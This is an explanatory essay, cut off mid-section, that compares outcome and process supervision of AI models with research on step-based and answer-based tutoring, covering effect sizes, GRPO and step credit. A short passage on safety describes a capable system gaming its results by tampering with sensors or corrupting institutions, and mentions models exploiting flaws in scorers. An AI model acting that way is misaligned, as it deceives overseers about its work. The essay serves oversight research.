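# Feedback granularity in AI oversight: evidence from step-based tutoring

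## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps, for students and for AI systems

Feedback granularity, or grain, is the amount of work a learner does between one piece of feedback and the next. A teacher who marks only the last line of a solution gives coarse-grained feedback. Marking every line is finer-grained, and interrupting the student mid-thought is finer still. Educational researchers have compared these approaches for decades, often using computer programs that tutor students in mathematics or physics.

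Developers of AI systems face the same choice. They can train or judge a system by its final result alone (outcome supervision) or by the steps it takes to get there (process supervision). The choice may affect how well the system learns, and it also affects whether people can rely on work whose result they cannot check. The tutoring experiments are useful here because many of them varied the granularity of feedback while keeping the subject matter the same, or trying to.

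### The two loops of a tutoring program

The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006), described tutoring programs as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task, such as an algebra problem, and mainly chooses the next task. The inner loop runs once per step. A step is a unit of work that a learner would normally write down or carry out on the way to an answer, such as typing an equation, drawing a vector, or switching off the power supply in a simulated repair. Clicking "Save" or asking for help doesn't count. Within the inner loop, the program can mark the step right or wrong, offer a hint, and update its estimate of what the student knows. The outer loop can then use that estimate to choose the next task.

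Answer-based tutoring programs have no inner loop. They set a problem, collect the answer, comment on it and move on. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014), in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, note that this approach is common for simple tasks such as translating a word or adding two fractions. For problems hard enough that students reach for scratch paper, a designer can use step-based tutoring, in which students enter their intermediate work and the program responds to each step. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* contrasts the two approaches using physics homework. A student using WebAssign solves the problem on paper, types in the answer and learns whether it is correct. A student using Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn and his colleagues built, enters the vectors and equations one at a time, and each turns green or red.

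Students produce each step by making smaller inferences. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS are intelligent tutoring systems), measured the grain of tutoring roughly as the number of inferences between one interaction and the next. Suppose a student has 2.3x = 42.45 and next writes x = 18.46. VanLehn counts three mental events behind that line: dividing by 2.3, getting 18.4565, and rounding, though he could as well have counted one. Designers need the finer description if they want to advise students about rounding, but not if they expect students to catch their own rounding errors. Substep-based tutoring responds to these inferences, usually through dialogue. Human tutors can work at this grain too, since a student who reasons aloud lets the tutor step in at almost any inference.

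The grain of feedback is separate from its timing. Andes colours each step immediately. SQL-Tutor, which teaches students to write database queries, gives no feedback until the student clicks "Submit", then analyses all the steps entered so far. Sherlock, a trainer for aircraft electronics technicians, mostly holds its comments until the repair is finished, though it blocks a step that would wreck the equipment or hurt the student. All three give feedback on steps. The distinction matters for AI training because a developer can score every step of an attempt long after the attempt has ended.

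### One mistake, three tutors

VanLehn uses a common algebra error to show the kinds of help a program can offer. A student solving 2 + 3x = 20 adds the 2 and the 3, writes 5x = 20, divides by 5, and gets x = 4 instead of 6. The student has ignored the rule that multiplication comes before addition.

An answer-based tutor receives only the final answer, 4. It marks the answer wrong and perhaps adds a general hint about getting x alone on one side. The student must then search for the mistake, even though half of the working, the division, was correct. The search is easy with two lines of working but would not be with twenty.

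If a student solving 3x + 2 = 20 types 5x = 20, a step-based tutor turns the line red before the student goes on to divide. If the student asks for help, the program can display increasingly specific hints: get x by itself, then subtract 2 from both sides, and finally the step itself, 3x = 20 − 2, which tutoring researchers call the bottom-out hint. A program that recognises the particular error can also point out that the student seems to have added 2 and 3, and explain why that is not allowed.

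A substep-based tutor might handle the same red line by asking which operation in 2 + 3x comes first. The student answers "multiplication". The tutor asks what the 3 multiplies, and once the student has said "x", it asks whether the 3 can still be added to the 2. The student rewrites the line only after several such exchanges.

These last two tutors can both talk about the order of operations, but they differ in whether the student has to respond between one inference and the next. *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?* (Chi, Jordan and VanLehn, 2014) gives a real example of each, in which the student must write an equation for the kinetic energy of a falling rock. A student who asks Andes for help four times in a row gets a suggestion to work on the definition of kinetic energy, a question about the rock's energy, the definition in words, and finally the equation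 to write. Cordillera, a tutor that works through dialogue, can ask the student to name the principle first, wait for the reply, and then either ask for the equation or supply it. The physics is the same, but Cordillera has an extra point at which the student commits to an answer and the tutor can react.

To compare such tutors, researchers test the students afterwards and report an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two groups' mean scores, measured in standard deviations:

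*d* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation within the groups

If one class averages 70 points and another 65, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, the average student in the stronger class would score higher than about 69% of the weaker class. VanLehn's average values of *d* for various kinds of tutoring, compared with no tutoring, range from about 0.3 to 0.8.

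### How developers train a model with rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

In each training cycle, the developer's software gives the model a problem, and the model produces a rollout, one complete attempt from the first token to the final answer. The rollout then receives a score. For mathematics, the score can come from a simple program that compares the final answer with a stored one and returns 1 or 0; for code, it can come from a set of tests that the code passes or fails. The training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly based on the score, and the cycle starts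 again with new rollouts.

A bare score is hard to interpret, however. A 1 on a problem that the model always solves is no news, while a 1 on a problem that it almost never solves is worth a lot. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same problem. The model produces a group of rollouts, and each one's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

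advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model tries to solve 2 + 3x = 20 eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

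Under outcome supervision, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The rollout that went wrong at 5x = 20 then divided correctly, but the update discourages the division as well as the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result, and rewarding each step is one way to address it. GRPO has a version that uses step rewards. It puts the step scores on a common scale across the group and credits each token with the scores of its own step and all later steps, so a later mistake still lowers the credit given to a correct earlier step.

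The step scores have to come from somewhere, and usually they come from a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of another model's work. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set it beside its coarser counterpart, the outcome reward model. If *p* is the problem and the solution consists of steps τ₁ to τₙ, the two compute

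outcome reward model: *r* = *R*(*p*, τ₁ … τₙ)

process reward model: *rᵢ* = *R*(*p*, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

Feedback on answers gives one score for the whole solution, while feedback on steps scores each step based on the problem and the steps before it.

Developers define that number differently. Liu and colleagues explain that some train the model to predict whether the step itself is correct, and others train it to predict how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from there. The two predictions differ when a step is true but useless, such as a valid equation that doesn't help solve the problem. Tutor designers have also had to decide how to treat such steps. Andes colours any true equation green, whether or not it helps. The instructors who worked on it considered a third colour, yellow, for correct steps off the best path, but dropped the idea to keep things simple.

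A step is less clearly defined in a model's output than in a tutoring program. Andes has separate tools for vectors and equations, so its designers decided in advance what counts as a step. A language model writes continuous text, which someone has to divide into steps. Some of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey score every token, while others merge neighbouring steps into larger ones. "Process supervision" can therefore mean feedback on units of quite different sizes from one experiment to the next.

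### Two reasons to supervise steps

One reason to mark each step is that the system may learn better, because marks along the way give more information about what to change than a single mark at the end of a long attempt. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that a reward model trained on step labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final results, though Liu and colleagues find the advantage less clear when developers use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

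The other reason is trust, and it would hold even if step feedback taught a model nothing extra. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, argue this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. Archaeologists similarly trust a date for the first stone tools because of their reasoning about the sediment in which the tools lay.

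The essay applies this to tasks whose results come too late or never, such as decades-long forecasts or policy decisions. It also gives the everyday example of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A careful reader would define the question, search for studies, exclude those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combine the rest. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still check each step.

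Safety is another argument for feedback on steps. A system that developers optimise for good-looking results has an incentive to make results look good by any available means. Ought lists tampering with sensors and corrupting institutions among the means open to a very capable system. The incentive goes away if nobody rewards results.

All of this works only if people can break the long task into short ones that make sense on their own and then judge the short ones, which is a lot to ask. Where reviewers can't tell a good step from a merely plausible one, looking at steps only shifts the difficulty from judging the result to judging the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun also acknowledge that training a whole system on its results will almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that this approach displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

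One of the two reasons can hold without the other, which is easy to miss because the term "process supervision" covers both. For example, a process reward model that predicts the chance of reaching the right answer is trained on labels that depend on final answers somebody could check. It may well help a model learn mathematics, but there are no such labels for a thirty-year forecast, so the developer has to hope that the reward model's accuracy carries over from other tasks. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models do badly on problems unlike the ones they were trained on. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a stricter form of process supervision, in which people accept a step because they can see why it is right.

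### What corresponds to what

| In tutoring | In AI training and oversight |
|---|---|
| Student | Model |
| One attempt at a problem | One rollout |
| Step, such as an equation | Step, such as a line of reasoning or a tool call (the model's use of another program) |
| Inference within a step | A token or a short run of tokens |
| Answer-based tutoring | Outcome supervision |
| Step-based tutoring | Process supervision |
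| The program's check on each step | Process reward model or human reviewer |
| Test without the tutor | Use without step-level checks |

The match is good enough to make the tutoring experiments worth reading. It is loose in four places.

A reward is a number, so it can't explain a principle the way a tutor's hint can. When a student working on an elevator problem in Andes asks for help, the hints explain that a slowing object accelerates against its direction of motion, which the student can apply to the next problem. The closest thing in tutoring to a step reward is marking a step red or green without a hint, and tutors seldom stop there. VanLehn remarks that students who get right-or-wrong marks without hints often guess repeatedly and then give up. So when a step-based tutor outperforms an answer-based one, its hints may be part of the reason, and ordinary reinforcement learning has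 no counterpart to them. Some reward models write a critique before giving a score, but a training method like GRPO uses only the score.

Students make far fewer attempts than AI systems do in training. The ten students whom Ranganathan and colleagues recorded finished an average of 5.9 problems each in a two-hour session, and those in the study by Chi and colleagues solved seven. A training run with a thousand updates, each on 500 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, comes to eight million attempts. With that many attempts, which students don't have time for, even coarse feedback can discourage a bad habit. If the habit lowers the success rate, the average over many rollouts will eventually count against it, even though no single reward identifies it. But the large number of attempts also gives a model far more chances to stumble on a flaw in whatever is scoring it.

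A tutoring program also needs an answer key, or at least a way of generating one. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, illustrates this with two essay questions. For "Why is the sky blue?" a program can check that the essay covers what happens to the shorter wavelengths of light. For "Why are the blues popular?" it can help only with mechanics such as grammar, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument. An overseer of an advanced AI system may face the second kind of question most of the time. Of the limits on the list, this one restricts the tutoring evidence most. The evidence bears on whether step feedback helps a learner learn, but hardly at all on whether checking steps makes work trustworthy when the checker doesn't know the answer.

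Finally, students are tested without the tutor, but an AI system may or may not keep its step-level feedback after training. In the study by Chi and colleagues, students took a pretest, solved training problems with a tutor, and then took a posttest without one, so the effect size reflects what they could do by themselves. A student who performs well only with the tutor has not learned the material. Some developers similarly use step scores in training and then deploy the model without them. Others keep a reward model running to choose among candidate solutions, or have people review an agent's steps as it works. In those cases it may not matter much that the system would do worse without the checks, as long as someone can afford to keep them running.

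## How much students learn from step feedback and from answer feedback

Many researchers long believed that finer feedback produced far more learning. In 2011, VanLehn summarised the common view that, compared with teaching the same content without a tutor, answer-based programs raised test scores by 0.3 standard deviations, intelligent tutoring systems by 1.0 and adult human tutors by 2.0. Most intelligent tutoring systems respond to steps or to the inferences within them. Gains of these sizes would move a student from the middle of the class to the 62nd, 84th and 98th percentiles, respectively.

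*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) lists the separate bodies of work behind the three numbers. The 0.3 comes from Chen-Lin Kulik and James Kulik's 1991 review of 165 studies. The 1.0 comes from a 1995 article by John Anderson and colleagues that summarised several influential studies, and the 2.0 from a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom.

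### Bloom's two standard deviations

Bloom drew on dissertations by two of his graduate students, Anania and Burke. Each compared an ordinary class with two groups that used mastery learning, in which students keep working on a unit until they have mastered it. One of the mastery groups also had trained undergraduates as tutors. Mastery learning without tutors put students 1.2 standard deviations above the ordinary class, and the tutors added another 0.8, for a total of 2.0. Neither Anania nor Burke had a group with tutors but without mastery learning, so, as Kulik and Fletcher point out, they never measured tutoring by itself.

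Mastery learning is a rule about when to move to the next task, so it belongs to a tutor's outer loop, while feedback on steps belongs to the inner loop. More than half of Bloom's effect thus appeared without any tutor and had nothing to do with the grain of feedback. The remaining 0.8 is also hard to interpret. LearnLab notes that Bloom's tutors set a higher threshold for mastery than the comparison groups had, and a higher threshold could raise scores no matter who teaches. Michelene Chi (2001) puts the gain from tutoring at about one standard deviation after factoring out mastery.

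Other research on human tutors has found smaller gains. Kulik and Fletcher list five reviews whose average gains range from 0.30, for adult tutors in elementary schools, to 0.79, for the ten studies VanLehn collected. The median is 0.40. VanLehn's average drops to 0.68 without Anania's dissertation.

### VanLehn's ten comparisons

VanLehn's 2011 review sorted experiments by the grain of the tutoring and averaged the results for every possible pair of conditions. "No tutoring" meant instruction that taught the same content without a tutor, for example through a textbook. A positive effect favours the first condition named. The last column gives the share of individual effects that were statistically reliable, meaning too large to put down to chance. VanLehn gives the averages as follows:

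| Comparison | Mean effect (*d*) | Number of effects | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based vs no tutoring | 0.31 | 165 | 40% |
| Step-based vs no tutoring | 0.76 | 28 | 68% |
| Substep-based vs no tutoring | 0.40 | 26 | 54% |
| Human vs no tutoring | 0.79 | 10 | 80% |
| Step-based vs answer-based | 0.40 | 2 | 50% |
| Substep-based vs answer-based | 0.32 | 6 | 33% |
| Human vs answer-based | −0.04 | 1 | 0% |
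| Substep-based vs step-based | 0.16 | 11 | 0% |
| Human vs step-based | 0.21 | 10 | 30% |
| Human vs substep-based | −0.12 | 5 | 0% |

Step-based programs were almost as effective as human tutors, with effect sizes of 0.76 and 0.79, and both were less effective than commonly believed. VanLehn attributed the similar results to an "interaction plateau", where students learn more as feedback moves from answers to steps, but making feedback even finer doesn't increase their gains further.

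The two parts of that claim have very different amounts of evidence behind them. Twenty-six direct comparisons address the finding that step-based, substep-based and human tutoring work about equally well. Only two compare step-based with answer-based tutoring, which is the comparison that matters most to anyone choosing between marking steps and marking results. One of those two found a statistically reliable difference.

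### Why the step advantage is uncertain

Most of the apparent advantage of step feedback comes from comparing each type of program with no tutoring and subtracting the results. Step-based programs beat no tutoring by 0.76 and answer-based programs beat it by 0.31, so step feedback seems to add 0.45. The two studies that compared them directly average 0.40, which looks close to that estimate.

The same table makes it possible to test this method on other pairs, and it does badly:

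| Comparison | By subtraction | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Step-based vs answer-based | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Substep-based vs answer-based | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Human vs answer-based | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| Substep-based vs step-based | −0.36 | 0.16 |
| Human vs step-based | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Human vs substep-based | 0.39 | −0.12 |

Subtraction gets the direction of the difference wrong in three of the six pairs. Some of this is noise, since only one experiment compared human with answer-based tutoring. But the direct comparison of substep-based with step-based tutoring averages 11 effects, and its result still differs from the subtraction estimate by half a standard deviation. The close match between the two estimates for step-based against answer-based tutoring may well be luck.

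A different subtraction gives a smaller advantage. Substep-based programs beat answer-based ones by 0.32 and step-based ones by 0.16, so step-based programs would beat answer-based ones by only 0.16. This estimate uses 17 effects, none from the "no tutoring" rows. Step feedback probably helps more than answer feedback, since both subtractions and the two direct comparisons show an advantage for step feedback, but that advantage could easily be half as large as the headline figures suggest.

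Subtracting one mean from the other isolates the effect of grain only if the two sets of studies are otherwise alike, and these sets differ in several ways, including age. The answer-based row has the same count and mean as Kulik and Kulik's 1991 review, so VanLehn appears to have taken the whole row from that review, and its studies would all be at least twenty years older than his article. Evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems are mostly more recent. Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014) found in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* that researchers began publishing these evaluations in significant numbers only around 1997.

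Gains also vary with subject and school level. In the evaluations that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed, intelligent tutors raised scores by 0.40 in mathematics and 0.72 in other subjects, and by 0.44 in schools and 0.75 in colleges and other postsecondary settings. The average gains in two sets of studies with different mixes of subjects and students could therefore differ by 0.2 or 0.3 even if the tutors were equally good.

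The comparison group can matter even more. Ma and colleagues set aside nine effects in which the control students received no instruction, and there the tutored students were ahead by 1.23. Among studies with an instructed control group, the average was 0.41. Kulik and Fletcher found an average of only 0.18 in six reports whose control students read text taken from the tutor or watched recordings of other students being tutored.

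VanLehn's review included such studies, and Kulik and Fletcher think this explains his low figure of 0.40 for substep-based tutoring. In their own collection, where every control group received conventional teaching, step-based tutors averaged 0.60 and substep-based tutors 0.63. Because the choice of control group can change an average this much, VanLehn's figure is a poor reason to believe that substep feedback harms learning.

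Results vary a great deal even with the same software. Kulik and Fletcher describe a study by Koedinger and Anderson (1993) of a geometry tutor in three teachers' classes. The tutor raised scores by 0.96 with a teacher who had used such programs before and walked around the room helping individual students. Scores fell by 0.23 with the two teachers who were new to such programs and graded papers while their students worked. Andes, a physics tutor, raised scores on hour exams at the US Naval Academy by 0.21 in its first year, and by an average of 0.57 after its developers had added problems and fixed bugs. The granularity of its feedback did not change, yet the improvement was nearly as large as the advantage of step feedback estimated by subtracting the effect of answer feedback from that of step feedback.

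The hints in step-based tutoring may also account for part of its advantage. VanLehn summarised about twenty studies of why human tutors are effective and found strong evidence for hints and feedback, but only weak evidence for other explanations, such as detailed diagnosis of the student's errors.

Some programs also teach extra content. LearnLab describes an experiment by Reif and Scott (1999) in which 45 students from one physics course did their homework in one of three ways. Fifteen worked in a small room with help from two human tutors. Another 15 used a computer tutor that gave immediate feedback and hints on each step and sometimes asked them to find the wrong step in a finished solution. The other 15 did ordinary homework and could get help from the textbook, friends and teaching assistants. The computer tutor beat ordinary homework by 1.01 and the human tutors beat it by 1.31, with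 no reliable difference between the two. But both kinds of tutor taught a particular problem-solving method that may not have been in the lectures or textbook, so some or all of the gain over ordinary homework could have come from the method.

### Why later reviews disagree

Later reviewers had more evaluations to work with, but their averages range from almost nothing to two thirds of a standard deviation.

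Kulik and Fletcher's review was the most favourable. From about 550 candidate reports, they kept 50 that had a sound design and a conventionally taught control group. Tutored students did better in 46 of the 50, and the median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student to the 75th percentile. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) found average gains between 0.01 and 0.09 for mathematics from kindergarten to the end of high school. Their 2014 companion review of college students found an average gain of 0.35. Ma and colleagues, who covered all subjects and levels, found an average between the highest and lowest of these.

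| Review | Coverage | Average gain | Comparison students |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanLehn, 2011 | 54 comparisons, science and mathematics | 0.58 | No tutor; some read text taken from the tutor |
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | 31 samples, school mathematics | 0.01 to 0.09 | Regular classes |
| Their college review, 2014 | 35 evaluations | 0.35 | Untaught, conventionally taught or human-tutored |
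| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | 107 effects, all subjects | 0.41 | Classes, books, other software or human tutors |
| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | 50 evaluations, all subjects | 0.66 (median) | Conventional classes |

VanLehn's 0.58 is lower than the 0.76 in his summary because the 0.58 combines step-based and substep-based programs. All five reviews predate tutors built on large language models, and their averages come mostly from programs whose designers had worked out the acceptable steps in advance.

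Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an intelligent tutoring system. Kulik and Fletcher counted only systems that help students during a problem as well as after it. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper used a broader definition and included several programs, such as Larson Algebra and Plato Algebra, that Kulik and Fletcher regard as answer-based. If Kulik and Fletcher are right about those programs, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's near-zero average partly measures the effect of answer feedback.

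Ma and colleagues called a tutor intelligent if it built a model of the student along several dimensions and used that model to adjust the teaching, whether or not it looked at steps. They therefore counted some answer-based systems as intelligent, and even some programs that gave no feedback. The ten studies of programs without feedback averaged 0.54 and the 86 with feedback averaged 0.42, but the difference isn't reliable. This is surprising if feedback is the main reason tutors work. However, the comparison is again between separate sets of studies, and the programs without feedback had other ways to help, such as choosing suitable tasks.

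Ma and colleagues also report a comparison that seems closer to the one needed here. In 15 studies, intelligent tutors beat other computer-based instruction by 0.57. The other software differed in how it adapted to students and perhaps in much else, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of step feedback. It is also oddly large, given that intelligent tutors beat ordinary large-group teaching by only 0.44. In an earlier review that Ma and colleagues cite, other computer-based instruction beat traditional classrooms by 0.31. Together, those two results imply a gap of 0.13 between the two kinds of software, less than a quarter of the gap in the direct comparisons.

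Kulik and Fletcher's 0.66 can't settle the matter either, because they excluded every study in which an answer-based program taught the control group. To conclude that intelligent tutors produce about twice the gains of answer-based ones, they compared their own average with the 0.31 from 1991. VanLehn made the same comparison using an older average for intelligent tutors.

Average gains in school mathematics were low, but they also varied with study length and publication type. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found gains of about 0.26 when students used a tutor for less than a school year and none when they used it for a year or more. Reports in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.30, while theses, conference papers and government or private reports averaged about zero.

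### The effect of the test

The type of test explains more of the variation in gains than any other factor Kulik and Fletcher examined. The average gain was 0.73 in 38 evaluations with local tests, which teachers or researchers had written for the course. It was 0.13 in nine evaluations that used only standardized tests, such as state or national assessments, and 0.45 in three that used both kinds.

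The gap also appears within single studies. Koedinger and colleagues (1997) tested students who had used an early version of Cognitive Tutor, a widely used step-based program for school mathematics. The students gained 0.99 on problem-solving tests that matched the course and 0.36 on standardized multiple-choice tests. Across 15 evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the median gain was 0.86 on local tests and 0.16 on standardized ones.

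This explains much of the difference between the reviews. Kulik and Fletcher's collection includes 18 studies of school mathematics, the subject in which Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found almost no effect. Those 18 average 0.40, but the eight that used only standardized tests average 0.10, close to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's 0.02 for such tests. The reviews still differ widely on tests tied to the course, where Kulik and Fletcher's figure is 0.72 and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's is 0.19. The broader definition of a tutor probably accounts for some of that gap. Poorly matched control groups may also contribute, since Kulik and Fletcher name three evaluations in the earlier review whose groups started between 0.76 and 1.09 standard deviations apart.

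It is hard to say which kind of test to trust more. A local test covers what the tutor taught, so it can detect learning that a general exam would miss. But the people who write it may also have built the tutor or want it to succeed. Kulik and Fletcher excluded tests that reused problems from the lessons, which removes the crudest form of bias but not subtler ones. Outsiders write standardized tests, but these may barely cover the skills the tutor taught. Cognitive Tutor, for example, trains students to solve extended problems, while many of the exams are multiple choice. Kulik and Fletcher recommend using both kinds of test. They interpret the results as showing that the tutors taught what they were designed to teach without weakening the skills that standardized tests measure.

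The evaluations with standardized tests were mostly large studies of Cognitive Tutor in American middle and junior high schools, so test type is confounded with sample size, subject and age. Some of the gap may arise because programs tend to be less effective when they move from an enthusiast's classroom to hundreds of ordinary ones. In a study by Pane and colleagues (2013), with nearly 10,000 algebra students in each of two years, Cognitive Tutor made no significant difference in the first year and raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations in the second, when teachers had used it before.

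Either way, large gains from step-based tutoring are mainly gains on problems like those the students practised. Similarly, when AI developers test a model on problems from the same source as its training problems, the test is closer to a local test than to a standardized one. The tutoring results suggest that an advantage on a local test can shrink to very little on a standardized test.

### The same problems with and without step feedback

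A better experiment would keep the students, problems and tests the same and change only the feedback. LearnLab's *Plateau study* describes a plan close to this, comparing physics students who work with human tutors, with Andes, or with a version of Andes without its feedback and guidance. The researchers expected the first two groups to learn equally well and the third to learn less. This design would hold the software constant, which the older comparisons did not. However, it would remove marks and hints together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered.

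*What Makes Problem-Solving Practice Effective?* (Borchers, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison in a school. Ninety-seven ninth-graders practised problems about linear graphs in two class periods, one with a step-based tutor and one on paper, and about half started with each. The paper problems required the same steps as the tutor's but gave no feedback. The tutor marked each step, gave hints, and didn't let students go on to the next problem until every step was right.

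During practice, the tutor seemed far better than paper. Students using the tutor attempted about 99 steps and eventually got 98 right, while those on paper attempted about 92 and got 45 right. Students using the tutor were also right on the first try more often, 71% of the time compared with 49%.

Yet students learned no more with the tutor than on paper. Scores rose by 13 percentage points after practice with the tutor and by 15 after practice on paper, a difference well within chance. The result varied with the topic. In a unit on plotting lines and deriving their formulas, students gained about 13 points with the tutor and 6 on paper. In a unit on interpreting graphs qualitatively, they gained 17 with the tutor and 27 on paper. Borchers and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that some tutor problems were poorly designed and that some students exploited the hints. Students exploited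 hints most often in the unit on interpreting graphs.

This trial was short, and the students were new to the software and had some technical trouble with it. It also compared step feedback with no feedback, which should have made a benefit easier to show than a comparison with answer feedback would. The count of correct steps was high partly because students had to correct each mistake before they could move on, which they could do by following a hint without understanding it.

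Test format made a clearer difference than feedback did. Every test had one part on the computer, with hints and marks switched off, and one part on paper. Whether students had practised on the computer or on paper, their scores rose by 18 points in the format they had practised in and by 10 points in the other.

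## Why checking each step can help: finding where the error is

The tutoring experiments leave the size of the step advantage uncertain, but step feedback should help because it shortens the search for a mistake. Suppose a solution has ten lines with three inferences behind each. A student told only that the answer is wrong has thirty inferences to check, while a student told which line is wrong has three. VanLehn uses this reasoning to explain why finer-grained tutoring should be more effective.

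He makes a similar argument about hints. A hint prompts a student to make a few inferences, which may be enough to reach the next check if it is only one step away. A student who has to get all the way to the answer will probably stall again.

Step feedback saves students from searching for the error. This should matter most when the chain of inferences is long and the student is a poor judge of which step is likely to be wrong. But finding a mistake quickly doesn't guarantee learning from it. In the school experiment by Borchers and colleagues, students with a step-based tutor corrected nearly every error and still learned no more than they did on paper.

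### The same problem for a model

A student can reread a failed solution and suspect some lines more than others. Ordinary outcome supervision penalises every token of a failed attempt equally, without locating the error.

A developer can aim the update better by tracking the chance of success. Let *V* be the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it carries on from a given point. The credit for a segment of the attempt, such as one step, is the change in that probability:

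*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before)

The last segment ends with a result, so there *V*(after) is simply the reward *R*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *V*₀ is the chance of success at the start and there are *n* segments, the intermediate values cancel when we add up the credits:

(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*R* − *V*ₙ₋₁) = *R* − *V*₀

The total depends only on the result and on how likely success was at the start. The formula shows where in the attempt the chance of success rose or fell, but it adds no information about whether the attempt succeeded.

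Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, apply this to models that use tools such as a search engine. They divide an attempt with one search into three segments: writing the query, extracting the relevant facts from the results, and giving the answer. Suppose the model starts with a 0.4 chance of success. A good query raises it to 0.8, but the model then copies the wrong date from the results, which lowers it to 0.1, and the answer is wrong. The credits are +0.4, −0.7 and −0.1, which add up to −0.4. The query earns positive credit even though the attempt failed. A search for something the model already knew would barely change *V* and so earn almost no credit.

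### Ten steps and one mistake

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and it can't recover from an error. At the start, *V* is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. Each correct step leaves fewer chances to go wrong, so *V* rises, reaching 0.9⁴ = 0.656 after six. If the model then makes its first error at step seven, *V* drops to zero and stays there.

| Steps | Chance of success, before and after | Step credit | Outcome-only credit |
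|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, all correct | 0.349 → 0.656 | +0.307 in total | −0.349 each |
| 7, the first error | 0.656 → 0 | −0.656 | −0.349 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 | −0.349 each |

The step credits add up to −0.349, as they should. Outcome-only credit has the wrong sign for six steps and is too mild on the seventh. It also penalises three steps that could no longer affect the result. (GRPO would divide the outcome-only figures by the group's standard deviation, which changes their scale but not their sign.)

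Outcome supervision gives correct steps the right credit on average, so it doesn't teach the model to avoid them. Over many attempts, a correct first step belongs to a failure 61% of the time, earning −0.349, and to a success 39% of the time, earning +0.651. The average is +0.039, which is exactly the step credit for a correct first step. But outcome-only credit is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, so it takes roughly 160 attempts before the uncertainty in the average shrinks to the size of the average itself. With exact values of *V*, step credit for a correct first step would be +0.039 every time.

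### Estimating the chance of success

The exact values of *V* are unknown, but developers can estimate them without asking people to label steps. The most direct way is to stop at some point in an attempt, let the model finish it several times from there, and count the successes. In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use eight continuations from each point. To see whether eight are enough, they compared the results with estimates from 32. In 92.3% of cases, the two estimates agreed on whether a segment had raised or lowered the chance of success. With only two continuations, agreement fell to 74.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the smaller samples were drawn from the same 32.

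Sampling takes a lot of computation because each point needs its own set of continuations. The alternative is to train a predictor of *V*. Kumar and colleagues train a small network, called a critic, attached to the language model, to predict the final result from the text at each segment boundary. With careful preparation before the main training, the critic's predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.238 without that preparation. An error of 0.238 would obscure most of the credits in the ten-step example.

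*AutoPSV* (2024) uses a similar predictor to produce step labels. A verifier trained on final answers outputs a confidence score after each step, and the method marks the first error at the step where the score drops by more than a set threshold.

The credit for a step has to be the change in *V*, not its level. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a model rewarded for the change has the same best strategy as one rewarded for the outcome, whichever model's chances of success define *V*. They also show that rewarding the level can lead to a worse strategy. The levels don't cancel when added up, so the total reward no longer tracks the result.

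### How often outcome credit has the wrong sign

Outcome-only credit is wrong about most of the steps in the ten-step example, but that example is artificial. Jia, Zhou and colleagues measured the problem in a real training run of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions in a text. During training, they made it fill these positions from left to right. Over the first ten updates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they sampled continuations to estimate the credit for each segment of an attempt.

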